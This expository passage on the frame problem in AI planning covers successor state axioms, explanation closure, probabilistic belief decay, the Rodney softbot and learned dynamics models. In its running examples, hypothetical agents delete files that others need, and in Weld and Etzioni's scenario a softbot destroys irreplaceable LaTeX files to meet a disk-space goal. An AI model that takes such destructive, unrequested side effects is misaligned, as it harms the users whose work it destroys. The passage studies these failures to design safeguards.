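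For a fluent F, let γ⁺(a, s) be the condition under which action a makes F true in situation s, and let γ⁻(a, s) be the condition under which it makes F false. The expression do(a, s) means the situation after the action. The effect axioms become:

> γ⁺(a, s) → F(do(a, s))
>
> γ⁻(a, s) → ¬F(do(a, s))

By themselves, these allow F to change for other reasons, just as the axioms for painting and moving an object did. Reiter's completeness assumption rules that out by supposing that the lists contain every cause:

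> ¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → γ⁺(a, s)
>
> F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)) → γ⁻(a, s)

He also assumed that no action makes F both true and false at once. The four statements then combine into a single successor state axiom:

> F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true (γ⁺), or when it was already true and the action did not make it false (not γ⁻). Suppose F is true afterward. If it was false before, the completeness assumption implies γ⁺. If it was true before, γ⁻ must be false, because otherwise the second effect axiom would imply that F is false afterward. Conversely, if γ⁺ holds, the first effect axiom implies that F is true afterward, and if F was already true and γ⁻ is false, the completeness assumption implies that it stays true.

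For the shooting story, the axioms are:

> loaded(do(a, s)) ≡ a = load ∨ loaded(s)
>
> alive(do(a, s)) ≡ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

Loading the gun makes "loaded" true. Waiting is not listed as a cause of unloading, so the gun stays loaded, and the shot makes "alive" false. The unintended model is ruled out because in it the gun becomes unloaded without a listed cause.

The domain of 100 actions and 1,000 fluents would need 99,500 frame axioms. With successor state axioms, a designer needs 1,100 axioms, one successor state axiom per fluent and one precondition axiom per action, plus a standard set of axioms stating that different action names refer to different actions.

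Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, objected that this economy comes "at the cost of using hugely and implausibly bold axioms about nonchanges". The payroll program shows how bold they are. Suppose the designer believes that only a `stop` command can stop the program from running. Its successor state axiom is then:

> runs(do(a, s)) ≡ a = start ∨ (runs(s) ∧ a ≠ stop)

From this the agent can prove that after it deletes `rates.dat`, the program still runs. Without the completeness assumption, it could not prove either outcome. The axiom turns a gap in the designer's knowledge into a definite prediction. Because the logic is classical, the agent cannot withdraw that prediction when a test shows that the program has failed. The test result contradicts the axioms, so somebody has to change them.

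### Explanation closure and where Schubert thought it would fail

Reiter built partly on the idea of explanation closure, which Schubert (1990) developed from a proposal by Andrew Haas and presented in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*. An explanation-closure axiom lists the actions that could cause a given kind of change. For example, if a robot stops holding an object, it must have put the object down or dropped it. If a robot holding a box walks across the room, it must still be holding the box, because walking is neither of those actions. Nobody has to write separate axioms saying that walking, painting, dyeing and every other unlisted action leave the box in the robot's hand.

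Schubert wanted people to write these axioms by hand, because a list of a change's possible causes can include actions that are not known to produce it. Suppose a dropped cup breaks if it is fragile, and the robot does not know whether this one is. A program that minimises change will conclude that the cup survives the fall and is therefore not fragile. Schubert's closure axiom states only that if an object breaks, the robot dropped it. After a drop, the robot draws no conclusion about whether the cup broke. But if it finds the cup broken after an unknown action, it can infer that the action was a drop.

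Schubert gave a similar example with two adjacent windows. A robot that goes to the first may or may not end up next to the second, depending on where it stops. STRIPS would keep "not next to the second window" because that window does not appear in the operator. Schubert asked readers who found this harmless to imagine that the second window has no blinds and that a sniper across the street wants to destroy the robot.

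His own procedure checks an old fact whenever an action might have changed it. It tries to prove that the fact persisted, and separately that it changed. If both attempts fail, it marks the fact as questionable, so that later steps cannot rely on it. In the window example, it marks "not next to the second window" as questionable but keeps "not next to the door", because the door is known to be far from the first window. This persistence rule can therefore return "unknown" for one fact without making everything else unknown.

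Schubert also showed that reasoning in logic can be fast. For a stationary robot that picks up, puts down, drops and paints objects, he proved that looking up the last recorded value of "holding" gives exactly the same answers as the full axioms. With a suitable index, each lookup takes constant time on average. STRIPS-style updating is therefore logically correct when the right closure axioms are true.

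Schubert's axioms are much less likely to be true outside a closed room. One of them states that if an object leaves its location, the robot must have walked, and the object must be either the robot itself or something it was carrying. So if the robot picks up a box without walking, the axiom implies that nothing anywhere changed location in the meantime. Schubert acknowledged that this was absurd for the world at large. He considered restricting the axiom to certain objects near the robot, but found no general way to choose them, since even a distant agent may be able to affect an object.

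Adding more causes to the list does not solve the problem. Schubert gave the example of someone with bus fare in a pocket. A list of ways to lose money that includes only spending it is wrong, but if the list also includes theft, the person can no longer prove that the money will be there when the bus arrives, because waiting for a bus does not rule out a thief. Schubert concluded that there might be no uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents. He thought probabilities were more promising, since people know that a penny left on a sidewalk is more likely to be there the next day than a dollar bill.

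### Ramification and qualification

Even in a closed system, a designer who knows all the relevant laws may still have trouble linking their consequences to actions. The ramification problem is how to derive an action's indirect effects without listing them separately for each action. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, used a power plant's water supply as an example. A pump sends water into a container called a header, which feeds a boiler. One law of the system is that water enters the header if the pump is on and both the pump and the power supply are working normally.

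At the start, the power supply and pump are normal, the pump is off and no water is entering. An operator turns the pump on. The only direct effect is that the pump is on, but the law now requires something else to change. A policy of minimising change leaves three possibilities:

| | Power supply | Pump | Water enters the header |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Normal | Normal | Yes |
| Second model | Faulty | Normal | No |
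| Third model | Normal | Faulty | No |

Each model satisfies the law and contains one change beyond turning the pump on, so minimisation cannot distinguish the expected result from a mysterious breakdown, as in the shooting story. "If the equipment works, water flows" is logically equivalent to "if no water flows, the equipment does not work", although people would normally read only the first as describing a cause.

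McIlraith used the direction in which the designer wrote the law. It may change only the fluent after the "then", so turning on the pump can start the water but cannot break the power supply. An automatic procedure combines such laws with the direct effects to produce successor state axioms. For the water, the result is roughly:

> water enters after the action if and only if
> the pump is on and the pump and power supply are normal after the action,
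> or manual filling is on after the action,
> or water was entering before and the action did not stop the siphon

The last line is there because the header forms a siphon, which keeps drawing water once it starts. The method does not allow circular laws, in which one fluent determines a second that in turn determines the first. It also keeps Reiter's completeness assumption, so a fluent can change only through the effects and laws that the designer wrote down. McIlraith proved that the resulting axioms agree with a form of circumscription that minimises some changes before others. When there are no indirect effects, it yields Reiter's original axioms.

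The qualification problem concerns preconditions. In the power plant, an operator can turn on manual filling only if the alarm is off. A planner can infer from this that the action is impossible when the alarm is on, but to rely on the action, it must also be able to infer when the action is possible. McIlraith used earlier results by Fangzhen Lin and Reiter to turn the listed requirements and the laws of the system into complete preconditions. If the alarm were the only obstacle, the rule would become "possible if and only if the alarm is off".

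But a valve could be stuck or the handle missing. Such obstacles, like the leak in McCarthy's rowboat, can never all be listed, so the precondition is correct only if none of the unlisted ones occurs. If one does, the predicted effect doesn't happen. A missing ramification instead leaves an effect out of the prediction.

### Dennett's three robots

Dennett's essay opens with a robot called R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but does not realise that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

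This is a missed ramification, and Dennett attributed it to the STRIPS assumption. Later logical methods can handle it. Schubert included a law that an object is always at the same place as whatever carries it. He used it to prove that if a robot picks up a blue box containing a cup and walks to another location, the cup ends up there, the box is still blue, and a doormat elsewhere has not moved. The same law would imply that the bomb leaves the room along with the battery.

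The designers' next robot, R1D1, works out the consequences of its plan before acting. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes while it is working on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. A third robot, R2D1, can separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

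Unlike R1, the second and third robots have the necessary laws, but they need to reach the important consequence in time. Dennett imagined giving R1D1 perfect knowledge of every probability, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb would stay on the wagon. The robot would still have to find that fact among countless others, such as the near-certainty that the room would contain no live elephants.

A designer could make the search easier by telling the robot to derive only where the bomb and the battery will be. That works for this story because the designer has already picked out the danger. Gryz pointed out that what is relevant depends on the circumstances. If the battery were on the floor, the bomb's place on the wagon would not matter. If the air outside were cold enough to freeze the bomb, the temperature would matter, because pulling out the wagon might then be safe.

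Dennett acknowledged that he was using "frame problem" more broadly than McCarthy and Hayes had. According to Lormand, McDermott and Hayes protested that the philosophers' questions were unrelated to the original problem. Gryz quotes Hayes's complaint that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas".

### McDermott's objection, and a test

In *We've Been Framed* (1987), McDermott argued that the frame problem had never been an obstacle for any working AI program, because programs followed the "sleeping dog" strategy. The shooting story supports him. Hanks had written a program that computed how long each fact persisted, working from the past to the future, and Kautz notes that it correctly predicted the victim's death. STRIPS would give the same answer, since an operator for waiting would have empty add and delete lists.

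In a draft reply, McCarthy (1987) objected that McDermott had called logic inefficient without comparing it with anything specific, and added that logical arguments for persistence need not be long. Schubert's constant-time lookup later gave McCarthy's side a concrete example. By then, both sides had ways to carry facts forward with little computation.

Whether the facts are true is another matter. Suppose nobody has told the disk agent that the payroll program needs `rates.dat`. The agent deletes the file, does some other work and then tests the program. The methods handle this as follows:

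| Method | Prediction after the deletion | When the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | The program runs | The agent can replace the old record, but learns nothing about the cause |
| Circumscription of AB | The program runs | One of the agent's actions was abnormal, but any of them could be the one |
| Successor state axiom | The program runs | The result contradicts the axioms |
| Explanation closure, with file deletion missing from the listed causes | The program runs | The result contradicts the axioms |
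| Explanation closure, with no axiom for this fluent | No prediction | The result is new information |

Every method that makes a prediction gets it wrong. The method in the last row avoids the error only by not drawing the inference. The methods differ more after the test, when the file is already gone.

McDermott's observation is therefore accurate about the work of updating a model but has little bearing on whether the model is correct. A program with an unsound operator runs as quickly and smoothly as one with a sound operator. The unsound program would be "troubled" only if something compared its records with the world.

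## Beliefs that expire and the first software agents, 1982–1997

Under the persistence rules described so far, if nothing in the model changes a fact, the agent trusts it as much after a year as after a minute. Kautz's missing car and Schubert's bus fare showed why this goes wrong when other people can change things without the agent's knowledge. In *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, McDermott (1982) had already proposed giving each fact a limited lifetime, which is a partial remedy.

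### Facts with lifetimes

In the situation calculus, a situation lasts until the agent's next action, so the world waits while the agent thinks. McDermott wanted a logic for a robot whose surroundings keep changing as it plans. This makes the frame problem harder, because the robot has to infer what is true at the end of an interval in which almost anything could have happened. The logic includes this definition, put here in words:

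> a fact persists from a given moment with lifetime r if it is true at that moment and stays true until r has passed or an event ends it

Within a fact's lifetime, the program assumes that the fact stays true unless its other knowledge implies otherwise. If it learns that someone will remove a boulder in five years, it still concludes that the boulder will be there for the next four.

A boulder's location might have a lifetime of many decades, and a cat's might last minutes if the cat is asleep or seconds if it is awake. For a hot stove, McDermott chose 24 hours, because by then either a spouse will have turned the burner off or the house will have burned down. The lifetime allows for such outside changes even though the program has no model of the spouse's movements or of fires.

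When a fact's lifetime ends, the fact becomes unknown rather than false. Several colleagues suggested dropping lifetimes, since an unattended burner would stay on for longer than a day. McDermott kept them because people often "simply lose information" about things they last observed long ago.

A program must count a belief's lifetime from the observation that supports it. Suppose a rule states that whenever a cat is somewhere, it will stay there for five minutes. The program sees the cat at noon and infers that it is still there at 12:04. It then applies the rule to this inferred fact and concludes that the cat will stay until 12:09, and so on forever. McDermott avoided this by having an observation start a single persistence, which later inferences could use but not renew. The disk agent would make the same mistake if it copied its 10:00 listing into a new note at 11:00 and dated the note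 11:00.

A fixed lifetime also ends abruptly. With a lifetime of one hour, an agent would fully trust a record after 59 minutes and treat the fact as unknown after 61. It could not treat a dangerous action more cautiously than a harmless one, because the lifetime does not depend on how the agent intends to use the fact.

### Belief that decays with time

Thomas Dean and Keiji Kanazawa, computer scientists at Brown University, replaced the fixed lifetime with a gradually falling probability that a fact still holds. In *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning* (1988), they pointed out that an agent may have to believe a fact indefinitely because it cannot infer with certainty that anything ended it. Their *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (1989) gives the example of a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. The commuter can predict that the paper will be gone by the next ride, but not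 who will take it or when. A rule that keeps facts until a known event ends them needs that missing information.

Their system attaches a survivor function to each fluent, which gives the probability that the fluent is still true after a time t. The simplest is exponential decay:

> P(still true after time t) = e^(−λt)

The constant λ is the rate of decay. If λ is 0.05 per hour, a fact lasts 20 hours on average. The agent's belief in it falls to 0.95 after one hour and 0.67 after eight.

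Dean and Kanazawa wrote the system for a robot foreman that loads trucks at a factory. In one of their examples, the probability that a truck is still at the dock falls by 5% every 15 minutes, as drivers lose patience. After an hour it is 81%, and after four hours 44%. The foreman may also be unsure when a truck arrives, so the system updates its belief in steps:

> chance the truck is there now = 0.95 × chance it was there 15 minutes ago + chance it arrived since then

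If the truck is certain to come, and equally likely to arrive in the first or second quarter-hour, this gives 50%, then 97.5%, then 92.6%. Each step uses only the previous value, so the calculation is fast.

The system can learn decay rates from experience, as Pollock later argued an agent should. It records how long trucks wait before leaving unloaded and uses the average as the half-life, the time after which belief should fall to one half. This estimate is rough, because if departures followed exponential decay, the average would be about 1.44 times the half-life, and the system's confidence would fall too slowly. The system must also keep checking facts it believes, because otherwise it would never learn how long they last.

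A sudden drop in the learned curve can reveal a cause missing from the model. In Dean and Kanazawa's example, a foreman might notice that many drivers leave just after an announcement that the factory will close in 15 minutes, and the system could then add a rule for the announcement. They acknowledged that this may count the same departures twice, because the decay rates already include departures from every cause.

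Exponential decay also fits many facts poorly because it falls fastest at the start, whereas a driver who has just arrived will almost certainly wait for a while. Dean and Kanazawa showed that this could lead to a bad decision. If two similar trucks arrive one after the other, belief that the earlier one is still waiting has fallen further, so the planner may load the later truck first. Dean and Kanazawa added an initial delay during which belief does not fall at all, and set it near the shortest recorded waits.

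### When to check again

With a probability, an agent can compare the cost of checking a fact with the risk of relying on it. Let c be the cost of a check and L the cost of a wrong deletion. If a check would reveal any change, and any change would make the deletion wrong, checking pays when:

> (1 − e^(−λt)) × L > c

If L is 100 times c, checking is worthwhile once the chance of a change exceeds 1%. At λ = 0.05 per hour, the chance passes 1% after about 12 minutes.

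| Cost of a wrong deletion | Checking pays once the chance of a change exceeds | Time since the last check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 checks | 10% | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| 100 checks | 1% | 12 minutes |
| 10,000 checks | 0.01% | 7 seconds |

When the disk agent deleted a colleague's newly corrected `survey.csv`, its listing was five minutes old. The chance that a file had changed in that time was only 0.4%, so an agent that treated losing the file as equivalent to making 100 checks would delete it without looking. It would look first only if it put the loss at more than about 240 checks. Listing a folder takes a fraction of a second and the colleague's corrections took a morning, so a realistic figure is far higher. The formula is useful only if somebody gives the agent a sensible estimate of the damage.

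Decay also doesn't reveal an action's omitted effects. Suppose the agent tests the payroll program, deletes `rates.dat` a second later and then consults its records. It is still almost 100% confident that the program runs, because the survivor function depends on the time since the test, not on the agent's actions.

### A planner with a UNIX shell

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built Rodney, an agent much like the disk agent. *Building Softbots for UNIX*, by Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, describes it as a "softbot", short for software robot. Rodney worked in UNIX, an operating system that people control by typing commands. It used `mv`, which moves a file, and `compress` to change its environment, and commands such as `ls`, which lists files, to observe it. A user could tell Rodney, for example, to compress every file over 10 megabytes that nobody had modified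 for a week, and a planner would work out the commands.

Etzioni and colleagues wrote action models for more than forty UNIX commands. They chose software partly because it let them test an agent in a real environment without the camera and wheel problems that had occupied Shakey's builders. But UNIX was too large for any agent to know completely, and an agent's beliefs about it often went out of date as users logged in and out and renamed or deleted files.

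Rodney therefore used three truth values: true, false and unknown. Its action models also distinguished effects that change the world from effects that only change what the agent knows. Without this distinction, a planner could satisfy an information-gathering goal by changing the world. Suppose a user wants Rodney to find the file called `core-dump` and delete it. The planner could satisfy the first goal by renaming `paper.tex` to `core-dump`, and would then delete the paper. Etzioni and colleagues prevented this with a kind of goal called `find-out`, which the planner had to satisfy without changing the fact in question.

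### What a listing rules out

Rodney's designers kept the persistence assumption but dropped the global closed-world assumption. This made the agent more cautious but caused problems. To print every file in a folder, the agent has to establish that it has found them all. If a search fails, it has to determine whether another could succeed. An agent that treats everything absent from its records as unknown can keep looking forever.

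Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) solved this in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* with local closed-world information, a record that the agent's knowledge of one topic is complete. They built it into XII, a new planner for the softbot.

Suppose the agent runs `ls -a` on the folder `/tex` and sees `paper.tex` and `proofs.tex`. The `-a` option includes files that `ls` would normally hide, so the agent learns not only that these two files are in the folder but also that no others are. It cannot store "`foo` is not in `/tex`" for every possible name, because there are infinitely many. Instead it adds one statement to a separate database: "my records include every file in `/tex`." When it needs to know whether something is true, it applies this rule:

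> if the records contain the statement, return its recorded value;
> otherwise, if the agent has complete information on that topic, return "false";
> otherwise, return "unknown"

After `ls -a`, the agent can therefore conclude that `foo` is not in `/tex`. It can't conclude that `foo` is absent from any other folder, or that it knows the length of every file in this one. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives a similar example. If a user wants to send a memo to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University and the softbot knows of one Mitchell there, it can't assume that there are no others. But one command lists them all, and the softbot then knows whether it needs to ask which Mitchell the user meant.

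The rule would have prevented one of the disk agent's earlier mistakes. The agent had never listed the folder `backup`, so it would have lacked complete information about the folder's contents. Whether `backup` held a file called `survey.csv` would have been unknown, and the agent would have had to list the folder before moving a file there.

Complete information can also become incomplete because of the agent's own actions. Suppose the agent has run `ls -la` on the folder `/papers`, which shows the files' lengths as well as their names. Golden and colleagues distinguished information loss, in which the agent stops knowing something about a file already in the folder, from domain growth, in which a file arrives about which the agent may know too little. The last row of this table is an outside change that the agent does not observe:

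| Later event | Does the agent still know every file in `/papers`? | Does it still know every length? |
|---|---|---|
| It compresses `myfile.txt` | Yes | No, because of information loss |
| It moves in `xii.tex`, whose length it does not know | Yes | No, because of domain growth |
| It moves a file out | Yes | Yes |
| A colleague adds a file | No, but its records still claim completeness | No, but its records still claim completeness |

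In the first three cases, the planner can work out the answer from its action models. If a later step in the plan needs all the lengths, the planner can compress the file after that step instead of before it. If `xii.tex` has already arrived, the planner can measure that file and regain complete information. If the plan needs only the lengths of files in PostScript, a format for printing, and the new file is in another format, the planner still has all the lengths it needs. The planner has no such remedy for the colleague's file because it has no record that the file arrived.

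### Savings from not looking

The researchers tested the planner on UNIX problems, mostly simple file searches, with and without local closed-world information. For example, one task was to find a file of more than 5,000 words that contained the word "theorem". The softbot kept what it had learned from one problem to the next and had up to 100 seconds of processor time for each problem. Golden and colleagues reported these totals:

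| Problems | Local closed-world information | Plans examined | Actions executed | Processor time | Problems it failed to complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 were solvable | Yes | 420 | 55 | 109 seconds | 0 |
| The same 22 | No | 3,707 | 724 | 966 seconds | 8 |
| 14, all solvable | Yes | 373 | 55 | 94 seconds | 0 |
| The same 14 | No | 1,002 | 140 | 160 seconds | 1 |

The number of executed actions fell by a factor of 13 in the first set and about 2.5 in the second. The first reduction was larger partly because that set included impossible tasks. With complete information about the relevant folders, the softbot could conclude that no suitable file existed and stop. Without it, the softbot kept looking elsewhere. In a typical file search without local closed-world information, it ran 16 unnecessary `ls` commands and 6 unnecessary `pwd` commands, which show the current folder;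 with that information, it ran none. Maintaining the information added less than 15% to the time spent on each plan.

Three years later, *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, 1997) reported a hundredfold cut in the number of actions the softbot executed. On average, each closed-world inference took about 2 milliseconds and each update about 1.2 milliseconds. The method could miss some valid conclusions, but in the experiments it drew more than 99% of the ones the researchers wanted.

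These results measure how much work the agent avoided, not how often its records were correct. A second `ls` is redundant only if the folder has not changed since the first, and on a shared computer it could reveal a colleague's new file. Golden and colleagues assumed that the world changed more slowly than XII planned and acted, so no hidden outside event would invalidate the agent's information. Under that assumption the agent should never repeat a listing, whereas under the decay model the best number of repeats depends on how quickly the folder changes and how much harm a mistake would do.

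The running softbot did not rely on the assumption. Golden and colleagues explained in a footnote that it attached expiry times to its beliefs, including those about where its information was complete, and could recover from errors caused by incorrect information. The paper gives no further details. Designers have since used expiry times in the memories of language-model agents.

A claim that a list is complete may need a shorter expiry time than the individual facts on the list, because anyone can make the claim false by adding one item. If people add files to a folder at random, on average one every 20 hours, a listing has a 67% chance of still being complete after eight hours, even though every file on it may still be there.

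### An order to free disk space

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, considered other ways such an agent could go wrong. In one of their scenarios, a user tells a softbot to reduce disk use below 90%. It does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files, the source text of scientific papers, without backing them up to tape.

The softbot in this story can delete the file without having a false belief. Its model of `rm`, the UNIX command that deletes a file, includes the file's disappearance. It can predict the loss correctly and still go ahead because its goal concerns only disk space. Etzioni and Weld therefore argued that guaranteeing that plans achieve their goals is not enough to make a planner safe, since many plans may achieve the same goal with different side effects.

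The title of the 1994 paper refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni translated part of this rule into two kinds of constraint, `dont-disturb` and `restore`. In the definitions below, W₀ is everything true at the start, Wⱼ is everything true after the plan's j-th action, and Wₙ is everything true at the end. C is the condition to protect, Cθ is that condition applied to particular objects, such as one file, G is the goal, and ⊨ means "implies".

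> dont-disturb(C): for every action j and every θ, if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ
>
> restore(C): for every θ, if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Under `dont-disturb`, anything that satisfies the condition at the start must satisfy it after every step. Under `restore`, the agent may break the condition temporarily but must repair it by the end, unless the goal itself requires the change. For example, a softbot searching old mail may uncompress files as long as it recompresses them afterward.

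Both definitions compare the agent's results with the state of the world when it received the order. The agent must not create new violations but need not fix old ones. If a constraint protects the privacy of a person's files and one file is already public, the agent can leave it public. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every constraint of both kinds, so no set of `dont-disturb` constraints can be inconsistent.

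A `dont-disturb` constraint takes priority over the user's order, so the agent should refuse if the only way to free the space is to destroy protected files. The order takes priority over a `restore` constraint, so the agent should complete the task even if it can't clean up afterward.

### Four ways to repair a plan

To protect the LaTeX files, a user could require that every file either be on tape or still exist. Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If an effect could cause a violation, it must choose one of four repairs:

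| Repair | What the planner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accepts an effect that was already true at the start | The agent deletes a temporary file that it created during the task; the file did not exist when it received the order |
| Confront | Prevents the conditions under which the action has the harmful effect | Moving a file would overwrite another of the same name, so the agent first renames the other file |
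| Evade | Makes the effect harmless by satisfying another part of the constraint | The agent copies a file to tape before deleting it |
| Refuse | Leaves the action out and looks for another way | The agent deletes a different file |

Weld and Etzioni worked through the case of `rm paper.tex`. The command deletes `paper.tex`, which the planner calculates would violate the constraint if the file is not on tape. The planner can't disavow this effect, because the file existed at the start, or confront it, because `rm` deletes the file under all conditions. It must therefore put the file on tape or give up the deletion.

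The comparison takes little computation. For each action and constraint, it takes time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the number of basic conditions in the constraint. Weld and Etzioni had also considered scoring every outcome by how desirable it was, but an agent looking for the best score might have to examine every possible plan. Later researchers nevertheless returned to numerical penalties for side effects.

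For `restore`, the planner first finds a plan that achieves the goal and then adds steps to clean up. If that plan makes a mess that no action can undo, the planner abandons the cleanup, even if another method would have left no mess. Weld and Etzioni expected this to be rare in software and kitchens, where most actions are reversible.

### What the guarantee depends on

A plan that passes these tests is safe only under the usual assumptions of classical planning. The agent must start with complete and correct information and be the only cause of change. Its actions must have predictable effects. Each action's description must list every fact the action changes, including indirect effects, because Weld and Etzioni excluded general laws from which the planner could derive them.

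Suppose the user of the shared computer knows how important its programs are and adds the following constraint, where p can be any program:

> dont-disturb(p runs)

When the disk agent considers deleting `rates.dat`, the planner checks the constraint against the two effects in its model of `delete`. Neither effect is about whether a program runs, so the planner finds no conflict and adds the deletion to the plan without any of the four repairs. The payroll program then fails as before.

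If the description of `delete` included the conditional effect that any program linked to the file stops running, the planner would find a conflict. It could then confront the effect, perhaps by linking the program to a copy on the second disk, or refuse to delete the file. The constraint specifies which changes matter, but the planner uses the action model to predict which changes will occur. A user who adds a constraint without correcting the model may therefore feel safer without being better protected.

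A stricter constraint on an effect that the model does list can help. Rodney's users could stop it from deleting any files by applying a constraint called `hands-off` to the existence of files. This would have saved `rates.dat`, but it would also have prevented useful deletions. The disk agent could still free space by moving `rates.dat` to the second disk, and the payroll program would fail in the same way if it looked for the file at its old location.

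Incomplete or outdated information can also make the repairs fail. Suppose the agent evades the tape constraint by copying `paper.tex` to tape, and a colleague then adds a chapter before the agent deletes the file. The records still list the file as being on tape, though only the old version is there, so the deletion passes the test and destroys the new chapter. An expiry time on the record might prompt another check, but a user could also avoid this case by requiring that the current version be on tape.

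In July 1994, Etzioni and Weld acknowledged that these safety ideas were preliminary and had not yet been implemented in the softbot. They said the most important open question was how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information. They had already noticed that more observation could interfere with the agent's work. If an agent also had to prevent people from causing harm, as the second half of Asimov's law requires, it might reject useful requests and spend all its time checking for danger.

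## Learned models of how the world changes, 2007–2026

Rodney's designers wrote its action models by hand, so Weld and Etzioni's constraints could guard only against effects that somebody had thought to list. An agent can instead learn a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. If the disk agent had records of past deletions, including a few where a program stopped running afterwards, it might learn that deletion can have this effect even if no designer had listed it.

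A learned model can still contain the persistence assumption. A designer may build it into the notation for the learned rules or into the quantity the model predicts. It can also arise unintentionally, because most things in the training data stay the same or because the model leaves out some of what changes.

### Learned rules with a catch-all outcome

*Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2011; first published in 2007) describes a program that learns STRIPS-like rules from examples, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed. A rule consists of the conditions under which it applies and a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The rules use the same persistence assumption as STRIPS.

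The program worked in a simulated world of blocks with realistic physics and an unreliable gripper. A tall stack can topple in far too many ways to list, so Pasula and colleagues gave each rule an extra outcome called "noise", which has a probability but no list of effects. One of their illustrative rules covers picking up a block that rests on another block, when the gripper is empty and the stack is not too high:

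> 70%: the gripper holds the block, and the block below is clear
>
> 10%: nothing changes
>
> 20%: noise

A default rule applies when no other rule does. In the same illustration, it gives a 60% chance that nothing changes and a 40% chance of noise. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) describes one outcome that noise might include, in which the gripper grabs a blue cube and pushes everything else off the table.

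The program starts with only the default rule and adds or edits rules to improve a score. The score is the sum of the log probabilities of the observed results under the rules, minus half a point for each statement in the rules. A change that the rules can explain only as noise gets a probability of at most one in ten million, which lowers the score by at least seven points. Adding a rule can therefore raise the score even if the rule explains only one surprising result. In a worked example with three results, the score rose from −21 to −4.6 as the program replaced noise explanations with specific rules.

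In this way the program can find effects that a designer might omit. For instance, it learned that the gripper, when trying to pick up a small block resting on another, lifts both blocks 80% of the time.

Pasula and colleagues tested the rules by having a planner use them to stack blocks, with the blocks' average height as its reward. Doing nothing earned 9.2 on average, and a person directing the gripper earned 16.2. The full method came close to the person's score. Without noise outcomes, the program had to account for every accident with a specific rule, and its plans scored about the same as doing nothing.

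However, a planner needs to know what state follows an action, and noise does not specify one. Pasula and colleagues therefore reintroduced persistence for choosing actions. Their planner assumed the state had stayed the same, then multiplied the value of that state by 0.75. They called the method a guess and noted that a falling tower matters more if the goal is to build a tall stack than if it is to put every block on the table. The disk agent would apply the same discount whether the noise was a misplaced temporary file or a broken payroll program.

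The method also requires the agent to observe the complete state before and after each action, an assumption that Pasula and colleagues called "ultimately indefensible". If the disk agent's states have no fluent for whether the payroll program runs, the agent cannot learn that a deletion stopped the program, however many deletions it observes.

### Models that predict the change

Many dynamics models for robots have no rules. They take in a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and predict how much each will change:

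> predicted next state = current state + f(current state, action)

If f returns zero, the model predicts that nothing changes. PILCO, a robot-learning method from 2011, makes this prediction by default wherever the robot lacks experience. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes the method in full. PILCO learns f with a Gaussian process, which predicts a value by comparing a new input with the training inputs and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Before training, the expected change is zero everywhere.

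An input here is a state together with an action. Let d be the distance between two inputs, on a scale that PILCO learns, and let σ² be the variance of the changes it expects before it has data. Leaving out measurement noise in the next state, the method uses these formulas:

> similarity of two inputs = σ² × e^(−d²/2)
>
> predicted change = kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y
>
> variance of the prediction = σ² − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k

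The vector k contains the similarity of the new input to each training input, K contains the similarities among the training inputs, y contains the changes that followed those inputs, σₙ² is the variance of the noise in those changes, and I is the identity matrix. When the new input is far from all the training inputs, every entry of k is close to zero. The predicted change is then also close to zero, so the predicted next state is almost the same as the current one. The subtracted term in the variance nearly disappears too, and the variance rises to about σ², its value before PILCO had any data.

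Suppose a robot arm has made one noiseless movement of 2 centimetres, and σ is also 2 centimetres. The formulas give these predictions for new inputs:

| Distance from the training input | Predicted movement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 cm | 0 cm |
| 1 | 1.21 cm | 1.59 cm |
| 2 | 0.27 cm | 1.98 cm |
| 3 | 0.02 cm | 2.00 cm |

PILCO assumes persistence because it predicts the change in the arm's position, with an expectation of zero where it has no relevant data. Deisenroth and colleagues pointed out that its predictions therefore "remain constant" in those situations. If PILCO predicted the next position directly, with the same expectation of zero, the arm would appear to jump to the origin of the coordinate system.

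This default applies separately to each number in the state, which can produce physically impossible predictions. For example, a cart's state includes its position and speed. If the cart is moving at one metre per second in a state far from the training data, PILCO's mean prediction is that it will keep that speed but stay in the same position.

Because the variance grows, PILCO relies less on such guesses. Deisenroth and colleagues tested how much this matters on a simulated cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. Learning succeeded 94.52% of the time with the full model, but never when they kept the same kind of average prediction and ignored the model's uncertainty. The cart's first random movements rarely bring the pole near upright, so the model has to predict far from its data, and without the variance PILCO uses those predictions as if they were certain.

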